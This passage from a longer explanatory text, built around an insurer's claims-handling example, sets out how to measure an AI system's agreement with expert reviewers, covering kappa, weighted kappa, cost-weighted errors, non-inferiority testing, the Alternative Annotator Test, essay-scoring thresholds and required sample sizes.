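To find disagreements, the insurer needs two handlers to decide the same claims without seeing the draft or each other's answers. A second review of 100 claims takes ten hours. If each handler slips at random on 3% of claims, they will disagree on nearly 6 of the 100, and both will slip on the same claim less than once in 1,000 claims. Double review is therefore good at exposing random slips, but it doesn't expose a mistake that both handlers learned from the same manager.

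In adjudication, a further expert or a panel settles the disputed claims, which gives the insurer a label to train on for each one. As with any correction, the ruling needs a written reason, and it should also name the cause of the dispute. The adjudicator should see both handlers' reasons but preferably not their names, because the adjudicator may otherwise defer to the more senior handler.

*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) makes this kind of settlement part of building the system. Experts first define what the system may answer and what counts as a good answer. They then organize the documents it relies on, test and correct it, and keep checking it once it is in use. Testing usually takes three to five rounds, in which the AI system also proposes awkward cases and asks how to handle them. Software engineers can't overrule the experts on questions about the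 field. For example, a human resources expert might insist that the system never give a certain legally correct answer without advising the employee to consult a person.

In Gren and Dobslaw's experience, testing often shows that senior experts interpret company policy in conflicting ways. Their framework requires the experts to resolve the conflict in the documents, so that it isn't left to the system. They give no measured results for this. They also note that the documents often have a single owner. That owner presumably has the last word, which makes the standard consistent but may make it one person's.

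### Criteria that change during grading

People often can't write their criteria before they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine people who build products with language models as they created automatic checks for a model that picked out names in 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, the participants edited them and marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that reproduced their marks.

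The participants kept revising their criteria as they graded, which the researchers named criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw mistakes they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants initially failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Participants also interpreted the same rule differently. Several had a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol.

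Some of these changes were improvements, because the participants had noticed something that mattered. Others may have lowered the standard to what the model could meet. An insurer wants only the first kind of change from its handlers, so when they loosen a criterion, it should ask whether their reason would have applied before the system existed. Whenever a criterion changes, the insurer should also review the corrections made under the old version, or the training data will reflect both versions of the criterion.

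These nine people were new to the task and spent about an hour on it, so handlers with years of experience might revise less. But experience doesn't make judgements steady. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-written research ideas, including one that they rated twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Their priorities were steadier, with no measurable change in the importance they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities.

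The team also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 points even though its text had not changed. After the researchers corrected for this rise, no gain remained. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a real gain of up to 0.45 points. The insurer can use the same method by slipping a few old claims back into the queue each month. If handlers decide those claims differently the second time, the standard has changed, or at least the way they apply it has.

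Practice with the criteria may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria from one round to the next, but their judgments did not necessarily become more accurate. They tended to trust answers that listed more references, whether or not the references were good.

More recent tools draw criteria from the cases themselves. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built one that compares records with each other, proposes criteria and scoring rules, and lets an expert edit both. Eight experts who tried it mostly accepted the criteria but wanted to combine them in different ways. An emergency surgeon wanted rules that depended on context, because altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. A teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points.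 *RubricCraft* (2026) derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task, without needing a person to grade them first. At the insurer, that would mean drafting each difficult claim several times and asking handlers to write rules for the points on which the drafts differ.

### Majority vote or the full split?

Suppose three handlers decide the fence claim independently, and two approve it. The insurer can record either "approve" or the two-to-one split. The customer gets a single answer either way, so the choice affects only training and testing.

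A majority vote removes most slips. If each handler slips on 3% of clear claims, at least one of the three will slip on about 9% of them, but two will slip on the same claim only about 0.3% of the time. Keeping every answer would make those 9% of claims look disputed when they aren't. But when the handlers judge a claim differently, a majority vote hides the dispute, and the result can depend on who was on shift. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they weren't interchangeable. One chose "neutral" most often, and another was the most inclined to see a contradiction.

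Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full split of expert judgments for testing, because it distinguishes a system that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of experts. This requires enough reviewers per case, but 94% of cases in the HealthBench data had exactly two, so most disagreements were ties.

Whether the split survives training depends on the method. With supervised fine-tuning on all three answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives "approve" a probability of two-thirds, matching the handlers' split. With DPO on three preference pairs made from those answers, two favouring approval and one favouring rejection, the loss is lowest when the odds of "approve" have grown by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds grow fourfold, and a model that began at 30% would end at 63%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they grow about a thousandfold, and the same model would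 end at 99.8%. Engineers would normally stop training before that point, but the system could still look almost certain about a claim the handlers disagreed on, which is a serious drawback if the insurer plans to send uncertain claims to a person.

The two approaches work best in sequence, with the insurer first using adjudication to clear up slips, missing facts and vague rules, then keeping the reviewers' split on whatever remains. It still has to choose one answer for customers, because two people with the same broken fence can reasonably expect the same treatment. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman calls noise "the variability where you don't want it" and gives insurance as an example, since two underwriters with the same information should set similar premiums.

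### Can written criteria expose a firm's habits?

All of these methods rely on the insurer's own staff. Suppose its handlers have long been more suspicious of customers who write poor English. Two handlers will agree to reject a claim from such a customer, a panel from the same office may well uphold the rejection, and the system will learn to treat every similar customer the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, warns that human feedback can carry reviewers' biases and unresolved disagreements about values into a model. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice is especially exposed to this risk because it is designed to learn one professional's method.

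Defenders of written criteria reply that they make such habits open to inspection. A bias is hard to find in thousands of separate decisions, whereas a regulator could easily challenge an explicit instruction to "ask for extra proof if the customer's account is badly written". This reply has merit, but nobody is likely to write that instruction. Even respectable criteria can be hard to challenge if nobody recorded the reasons for them. *GAPS* (2025) makes this complaint about HealthBench, where physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale for prioritizing one over another.

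A system may also fail to follow the criteria it has. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench's AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but such agreement doesn't prove that a grader is applying the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. An AI judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A language model had rewritten the criteria, and some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain so many unchanged verdicts. Chopra and colleagues warn that the rules their own tool displays are after-the-fact explanations that risk giving "a false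 sense of objectivity".

The insurer can run the same check by changing a rule and seeing whether the system's decisions change. To find unwritten habits, the insurer has to test decisions directly, for example by giving handlers and the system pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's spelling and grammar.

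## How should agreement with experts be measured?

Suppose the insurer's handlers decide 1,000 claims in a week without seeing any drafts, approving 950 and rejecting 50. A program that approves every claim without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time. A screening system that reads the claims rejects 40 of the 50 that the handlers rejected and 30 of the 950 they approved, so it agrees with them on 960 claims, or 96%.

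| | Handlers reject | Handlers approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening system rejects** | 40 | 30 |
| **Screening system approves** | 10 | 920 |

The two differ by only one percentage point in agreement rate, although the rubber stamp would pay every invalid claim. When one answer is much more common than the other, most of the agreement comes from cases that a system would get right by always giving the common answer.

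### Correcting for chance

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach if each kept to their usual mix of answers but ignored the case in front of them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The rubber stamp approves all claims and the handlers approve 95%, so $p_e$ is 1.00 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. That equals the observed rate, so kappa is 0. The screening system approves 93% and rejects 7%, so its $p_e$ is 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.887. Its kappa is (0.960 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which is about 0.65.

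*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of AI models that grade other models' answers, calls the gap between the agreement rate and kappa "kappa deflation". The gap is 0.95 for the rubber stamp and 0.31 for the screening system. The paper also warns against substituting consistency for agreement. A model that always prefers whichever answer comes first will repeat its verdicts perfectly, and so will the rubber stamp.

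Kappa has its own weakness, which is that it changes with how common each answer is. Suppose the screening system's skill stays the same, so that it always catches 80% of the claims the handlers reject and wrongly rejects about 3% of those they approve. Only the mix of claims changes:

| Share of claims that handlers reject | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.7% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 0.65 |
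| 50% | 88.4% | 0.77 |

The two measures move in opposite directions even though the system is no better or worse. An insurer that requires a kappa of 0.6 would therefore refuse to delegate a queue with few bad claims but delegate one with many. If the storms bring a different mix of good and bad claims in November than in June, the kappas from those months are hard to compare.

Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In an extreme case, if the handlers and the system each reject 10 of 1,000 claims but never the same ones, they agree 98% of the time and kappa is slightly below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, encountered the paradox on qualities where nearly every rating was the same. This is less of a flaw in kappa than it seems, because two reviewers who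 never reject the same claim have given no evidence that they can recognise a bad one.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left out kappa because its validation cases were deliberately lopsided, and instead reported raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For a choice between two answers, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus one. The rubber stamp would score 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1. Those measures may suit a check on whether human labellers are reliable, but an insurer that relied on them would miss a system that approves every case, which is the failure it most needs to find.

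Agreement can also vary widely between parts of a task, which a single kappa doesn't show. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three AI models judge chatbot answers to users showing signs of psychosis, on seven criteria such as whether the answer validated a delusion. The models' average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for one model to a perfect 1.00 for another.

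### When some disagreements are larger than others

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is reasonable for approve or reject. But suppose the insurer allows three answers: refuse, pay in part and pay in full. A system that pays in part where the handler would pay in full has made a smaller mistake than one that refuses. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

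The answers are numbered in order from 1 to $k$. The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of claims on which the handler gives answer $i$ and the system gives answer $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With three answers, the penalty is 1/4 for a disagreement of one step and 1 for a disagreement of two steps. This version is called quadratic weighted kappa because it squares the distance between the answers. A linear version uses the plain distance, so the penalty for one step is 1/2.

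Suppose the handlers refuse 20 of 100 claims, pay 30 in part and pay 50 in full, and the system's totals for each outcome are close to theirs. The system and the handlers agree on 85 claims. If all 15 disagreements are one step apart, quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.87. If all 15 are between refusing and paying in full, it is about 0.50. Plain kappa is 0.76 in both cases.

The squared penalty is a convention, and the insurer should check whether it suits the claims being decided. Moving from full to partial payment might cost a customer £50 on one claim and £5,000 on another, but the formula applies the same penalty to both.

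### Missed rejections and false rejections

No single figure for agreement shows which kind of mistake the system makes. The screening system missed 10 of the 50 claims that the handlers rejected, a missed-rejection rate of 20%. It rejected 30 of the 950 that they approved, a false-rejection rate of 3.2%. The rubber stamp, which approves every claim, has rates of 100% and 0%. A system's two rates stay the same when bad claims become more or less common, provided the claims of each kind are as hard to judge as before.

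*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing an AI judge with a measure built from such rates. It objects that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas someone choosing a judge wants accuracy against known answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is 50% for the rubber stamp and 88% for the screening system. A related measure, Youden's J, adds the success rates and subtracts one, which gives 0 and 0.77 respectively.

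These are better summaries than the agreement rate, but averaging the two rates gives each kind of mistake a weight that nobody chose. With 50 rejections and 950 approvals, one missed rejection lowers balanced accuracy as much as 19 false rejections do, even though the insurer may think a false rejection is the worse mistake.

It can set the prices itself. Suppose it values a wrongful payment at £600, the average claim, and a wrongful refusal at £1,500, because the customer goes without money they are owed and may complain or leave. If the handlers' answers are right, the week's mistakes cost:

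| | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubber stamp** | 50 × £600 | 0 | £30,000 |
| **Screening system** | 10 × £600 | 30 × £1,500 | £51,000 |

With these costs, the screening system does more harm than approving everything, despite its higher agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy. It prevents 40 wrongful payments but causes 30 wrongful refusals, so it is better than approving everything only if a wrongful refusal is less than one and a third times as bad as a wrongful payment. People will dispute the costs, and some of the harm to a refused customer can't be converted into pounds. Still, stating the costs lets the insurer debate the ratio openly, while a target of "95% agreement" leaves it implicit and undiscussed.

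In the same counts, the system rejected 70 claims, 30 of which the handlers would have paid. A customer whose claim was rejected would therefore have a 43% chance that a handler would have paid it.

### What should the figure be compared with?

The simplest way to measure agreement with experts is against a fixed threshold. Covidence, a company that makes software for reviewing medical research, sets one for each feature according to how much damage an error could do and how closely people oversee the feature. Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* gives two examples, with thresholds for precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds).

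One Covidence feature suggests who sponsored a study, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Covidence required 80–85% precision and recall, and launched the feature after it reached 92.2% precision and 100% recall on 107 studies. Another feature would have excluded irrelevant studies automatically, with reviewers only auditing the list. Losing a relevant study could invalidate a whole review, so Covidence surveyed its users and required 98% recall. The feature averaged 98.6% but fell as low as 65.7% in some reviews, so Covidence withheld it. An insurer that looked only at a national average could launch a system that did badly in one region or on one kind of policy.

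A fixed threshold doesn't account for how well the experts agree with each other. If each handler makes mistakes at random on 5% of claims, two handlers will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). A system that never makes a mistake will agree with either handler on only 95%, so it would fail a 97% threshold. On a task where handlers agree 99.5% of the time, the same threshold would pass a system noticeably worse than they are.

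Agreement between two experts is a useful benchmark for an AI system's agreement with experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters and missing answers. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the AI models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, people scored 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Under a fixed threshold of 0.5, those models would have failed on the second group of tasks, even though they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

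But passing that comparison means little when experts barely agree, because it shows only that the system disagrees with the handlers no more than they disagree with each other. For the insurer, an alpha of 0.28 would be a reason to re-examine the written rules and the files before testing any system.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

A comparison also has to allow for chance. An ordinary significance test on very few claims will nearly always find no significant difference between system and expert, because it could hardly detect one, yet many people take this result to mean that the two are equally good. Medical researchers who compare a cheaper drug with an established one use a non-inferiority test instead. They decide beforehand how much worse the new drug may be (the margin), and the drug passes only if the data rule out a larger shortfall.

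Suppose two handlers and the system each decide the same 400 claims blind. Handler B agrees with handler A on 376 claims, or 94%, and the system agrees with handler A on 372, or 93%. On 18 claims only B agrees with A, and on 14 only the system does. The system is 1 percentage point behind, with a standard error of 1.4 points:

$$\frac{\sqrt{18 + 14 - (18-14)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.014$$

The one-sided 95% limit on the shortfall is 1 + 1.645 × 1.4, so the data rule out a shortfall of more than about 3.3 points. The system passes if the insurer chose a margin of 4 points and fails if the insurer chose 3. With the same percentages on ten times as many claims, it would pass even with a margin of 2.

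The insurer has to set the margin by judging how much harm is acceptable, because no statistical method can supply it. At 1,000 claims a week, a margin of 4 points allows the system to disagree with the handler on up to 40 more claims than a second handler would. The insurer should write the margin down before seeing the results, because someone who sees a limit of 3.3 points in the results can easily justify a margin of 4. It can also test each error rate separately, with a tighter margin for the more harmful error.

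An equivalence test is stricter because the system can be neither worse nor better than people by more than a set margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applied one to data labeling, replacing people's labels with a model's and checking whether alpha rose or fell by more than the margin. The model passed on film ratings but failed on fact-checking. Alpha with and without the model was nearly identical on both tasks, so similar averages evidently aren't enough to pass. The upper limit makes little sense for delegation, though, because it would fail a system for applying the shared standard more consistently than the handlers do.

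### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a procedure for comparing a system with experts that gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same cases, because with only two it could show only which of them the system resembles more. The insurer might have handlers A, B and C decide the same 100 claims without seeing the drafts or each other's answers.

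The test first leaves out one person, A, and compares how well A and the system represent the other two, B and C. On each claim, whichever of A and the system agrees with more of those two people wins, and a tie counts as a success for both. Suppose there are 100 claims, and A and the system give the same answer on 90, which are all ties. On the other 10, B and C both agree with A on five, both agree with the system on three, and split on two.

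The system does at least as well as A on 90 + 2 + 3 = 95 claims, so its **advantage probability** is 0.95. A does at least as well as the system on 90 + 2 + 5 = 97, for an advantage probability of 0.97. The test then asks whether the system's figure, $\rho^f$, is convincingly above A's figure, $\rho^h$, less an allowance called epsilon:

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

Epsilon is a non-inferiority margin: Calderon and colleagues accept a somewhat worse result from software because people are slower and more expensive. They suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, the system has to score above 0.77. A paired t-test comparing the gap of 0.02 with this margin gives a t-statistic of −6.3, which is too extreme to be luck, so the system wins against A.

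The same steps follow with B left out, and then with C left out. Three tests give the system three chances to win by luck, and their results depend on each other because each handler's answers appear in all three. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction addresses both problems by requiring stronger evidence. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the system were no better than the allowance permits. The correction compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 instead of the usual 0.05. The system wins against the handler with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and against every handler with a smaller p-value.

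The **winning rate** is the share of people the system beats. Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified if this rate is at least 0.5, but they allow a stricter requirement where the stakes are high. With three handlers, the 0.5 threshold means the system must beat at least two.

Suppose the rubber stamp takes the same test, and the three handlers agree on all 100 claims, approving 95 and rejecting 5. The rubber stamp ties with A on the 95 approvals and loses on the 5 rejections, so its advantage probability is 0.95 against A's 1.00. The gap of 0.05 is well within the allowance (epsilon) of 0.2. The same is true for the other two handlers, so the rubber stamp beats all three and has a winning rate of 1.0. The result would be the same with an epsilon of 0.1.

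Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of them a 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B passed on consistency, though it otherwise did poorly on that dataset, and it was the only model that gave 5s about as often as the experts.

The paper's remedy is to weight each case by how rare its majority answer is. Each of the insurer's 5 rejections would count for 20 and each approval for about 1.05, so the two groups would have equal weight overall. The rubber stamp's advantage probability then falls to 0.5 while the handlers' stays at 1, so the rubber stamp fails. The drawback is that half the weight now rests on 5 rejections, so by the paper's formula the 100 claims provide only as much evidence as about 19 equally weighted ones. Any insurer with few rejections should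 use this version and make sure its sample includes enough of them.

Epsilon needs as much care, because the choice of value can decide the verdict. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, the four models they examined passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3 and failed on all but one when it was below 0.05. Their rule of thumb also gives the most allowance where the people are most expert, because expert time costs most. That is defensible for labelling research data, where a wrong label adds some noise to a study. In claims handling, mistakes tend to do more harm in the work that needs more expertise, so a system that replaces specialists in house fires should probably get less allowance than one that replaces clerks. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of mistakes can be part of the justification, and that any value is valid if the researcher reasonably defends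 it.

### What the first trials found

The original experiments are now mostly of historical interest because the six models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. The ten datasets covered tasks such as reading restaurant reviews, judging emotional support for queer teenagers and describing skin lesions. With the simplest prompts, nearly all the models passed on four datasets, and none passed on two others. Across all the prompting methods, at least one model passed on nine datasets.

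Raw accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a model passed. GPT-4o passed at naming the relation between two words despite matching the majority answer only 38% of the time, which was respectable because people agreed with each other on only 33% of the relations. It failed at comparing chatbot conversations, even with a more generous epsilon, although it matched the majority 68% of the time.

Results also varied within a task. All the models that could read images passed the test for colour in skin lesions, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each aspect or domain separately and correcting for the total number of tests. An insurer with storm, theft and fire claims, and three handlers for each type, would run nine comparisons and then report which types of claim the system passed.

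Many organisations have only one person whose judgement they fully trust. For them, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting several less expert people and testing whether the system or the recruits agree more closely with the expert. Suppose the insurer has one senior fraud specialist and three trainees. If the system agrees with the specialist more closely than the trainees do, the insurer has a reason to give it the trainees' work, but not the specialist's. Calderon and colleagues add that choosing weak recruits would make the system look good and that their procedure can't fully prevent this.

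### Later uses and a successor

The test needs enough answers from each person to be meaningful. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared only 10 pairs of texts. That was too few, so the winning rate was useless and the paper reported advantage probabilities instead. An insurer would have the same problem if it divided its double reviews among so many employees that each did only a few.

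In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a model achieved a perfect winning rate on a task where people's average kappa with each other was 0.29. The model's kappa with them was 0.44, so it represented the group better than its members did, but the members had little common view to represent.

A pass is also weaker evidence when researchers try many systems and report the best. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to marking student answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 marking criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed, which is a better estimate of how often a combination chosen in advance would pass. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of the best combinations probably passed by luck.

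In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include the original test's three inventors, propose a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every case. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human answers to each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The model passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of these draws.

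The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, the model may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. If the handlers' alpha is 0.80, it may fall to 0.78. If it is 0.30, it may fall to 0.23. This avoids setting one fixed allowance for both easy and hard tasks. Because alpha corrects for chance, the test also catches a model that approves every claim. If three handlers agree on all 100 claims, replacing one of the three answers on each claim with "approve" would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.48, when no drop is allowed because the handlers never disagreed.

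In simulations with 200 cases, where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, the test accepted 98% of the models that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. They then tried 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt, 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairs passed. This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on the other four. On one of these, a dataset about loneliness, people's alpha was 0.90, and including even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

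One dataset, of small photographs, also had independent correct answers. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the task had clear answers, and people averaged 94% accuracy on it.

A margin that grows with disagreement becomes too wide when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which is still low for deciding who gets paid.

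### How essay scoring set its thresholds

Testing organisations have long had to decide when a machine may replace a trained marker. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out criteria that are still widely used. Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers. The average machine score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, because a machine can agree fairly well with markers while consistently scoring slightly lower.

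The threshold of 0.70 has a modest rationale. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that a correlation of 0.70 means the machine accounts for roughly half the variation in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. They work at ETS, a large American testing organisation, and think the usual statistics depend too much on the quality of the human marking. Their alternative estimates how well the machine predicts a "true score", the average that a response would get from an unlimited number of markers:

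$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error in predicting the true score}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means the machine's scores are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than giving every student the average mark. In one reported example, a test question met the conventional criteria for machine scoring, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference between the average human and machine scores, but its PRMSE was only 0.25. Calculating PRMSE requires more than one human mark on at least a sample of responses, which an insurer with double reviews would have.

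Agreement was only one of five kinds of evidence that Williamson, Xi and Breyer asked for. The other four concerned whether the machine suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, whether it works across different questions, and how it affects particular groups of students. They wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human markers in high-stakes tests, a more limited role than replacing them.

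Texas has gone further. In spring 2024, a scoring engine marked 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests, and about 72% of them received no human mark, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The state sent the rest to people, whose marks were final. These included a random sample of about 10%, as well as unusual answers and answers on which the engine had low confidence. Markers didn't see the engine's score, so the random sample provided a blind comparison. The contractor judged the engine by these criteria:

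| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | No more than 5.25 percentage points below that of two human markers |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | No more than 0.10 below that of two human markers; for essay totals, at least 0.70 |
| Difference in average score | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |

On short answers in the random sample, the engine gave the same mark as a human marker 87.1% of the time, while two human markers agreed 84.8% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.86 between the engine and human markers and 0.82 between two human markers. Every question in that sample met the criteria. In a smaller validation sample, one grade 10 question had missed the requirement for exact agreement, at 77.0% for the engine compared with 84.1% for human markers.

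The choice of measure can greatly change how well an AI system appears to agree with experts. When an engine marked the ideas in grade 4 essays from 0 to 6, its mark matched the final human mark 49% of the time. Another 40% of its marks were one point away, and weighted kappa was 0.87. It would be accurate to say either that the engine disagreed with the markers on about half the essays or that it easily met the agency's standard.

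The engine's apparent lead over people on short answers calls for some caution. The engine was compared with the final mark, which an expert had settled wherever two markers differed, while the human figure compares two ordinary markers with each other. The Texas report also notes that the answers supplied for retraining the engine were mostly ones on which two markers had agreed. This made human agreement look falsely high, so the contractor calculated it from the full sample instead. An insurer that discards disputed claims before testing would likewise overstate how often its human reviewers agree.

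Texas also compared the engine with human markers separately by sex, ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether students were still learning English. The insurer has reason to make similar comparisons. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 customers write poor English, handlers would approve 95 of their claims, and the screening system wrongly rejects 15 of those 95, out of 30 false rejections in total. The system then wrongly rejects 16% of this group's valid claims and under 2% of everyone else's, yet the overall agreement rate is still 96%. The insurer can use this comparison to detect unfairness that the system adds, but not unfairness already present in the handlers' decisions.

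The engine met the criteria, but this did not ensure that Texans would accept it. The results feed into the state's A–F school grades, and the head of the school administrators' association told the Texas Tribune (2024) that there should be some consensus on whether machine scoring was fair.

The insurer can adopt the form of these criteria more safely than their numbers. A wrong mark on one answer has little effect on a student's overall result. In the test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, the question whose scores they altered was worth under 5% of the total marks, and errors on different questions partly cancel out. A customer claiming for a broken fence gets one decision, and if it is wrong, decisions on later claims don't offset the error.

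## How many agreeing cases are enough, and over how long?

Suppose the system drafts decisions on ten claims and a handler approves all ten unchanged. *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review* (Newlin, 2026), a guide from a company that sells office AI agents, recommends ten such approvals in a row before an agent may act alone, or twenty if people outside the organisation see the output. The count restarts after a material error or a change in the task's rules, audience or connected tools. The guide keeps customer emails and payments under review however long the run, so the insurer couldn't use its rule for claims. But a manager might pick a number like ten, so it is worth working out what ten approvals in a row show.

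A system that is wrong on 10% of cases will still get ten in a row right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that is wrong on 26% will do so 5% of the time. By convention, a result rules out an error rate only if a system with that rate would do this well less than 5% of the time. Ten correct decisions in a row therefore rule out only error rates above about 26%, a limit called the one-sided 95% upper bound.

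The bound is not a forecast. As Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out, the simplest estimate after ten clean runs is an error rate of zero, and someone who started with no idea of the rate would put the chance of an error on the next case at about 8%. Their objection to ten is that it can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. (These are the designers of the Digital Apprentice, and they acknowledge that their own product still uses ten by default.)

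For longer runs without errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate $\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of cases. It comes from solving $(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred error-free cases rule out error rates above 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%.

### What do 250 and 1,000 cases establish?

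Few systems will agree with experts every time, so a practical rule has to allow some disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Suppose the insurer adopts the same numbers for claims.

Agreement on more than 98% of 250 claims allows at most 4 disagreements. A system with exactly 4 has an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the upper bound on its true rate is about 3.6%. Agreement on more than 99% of 1,000 claims allows at most 9 disagreements, and the upper bound for a system with 9 is about 1.6%. In both cases, the true disagreement rate could be well above the limit the threshold seems to guarantee, which is 2% for the first and 1% for the second.

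| True agreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 claims | Chance of passing on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 98.5% | 68% | 7% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% |
| 97% | 13% | almost none |

The larger test separates good systems from mediocre ones much better. It also requires a higher agreement rate, so a system that truly agrees 99% of the time will usually pass the smaller test but fail the larger one slightly more than half the time.

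If the insurer wants evidence that the true agreement rate is above 98%, it can allow at most 1 disagreement in a sample of 250 claims. But a system with a true rate of 99% would pass that test only 29% of the time. For evidence that the rate is above 99%, the insurer could allow at most 4 disagreements in 1,000 claims, and a system with a true rate of 99.5% would pass 44% of the time. To be strict without rejecting good systems, the insurer has to review more claims.

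### The cost of a narrow margin

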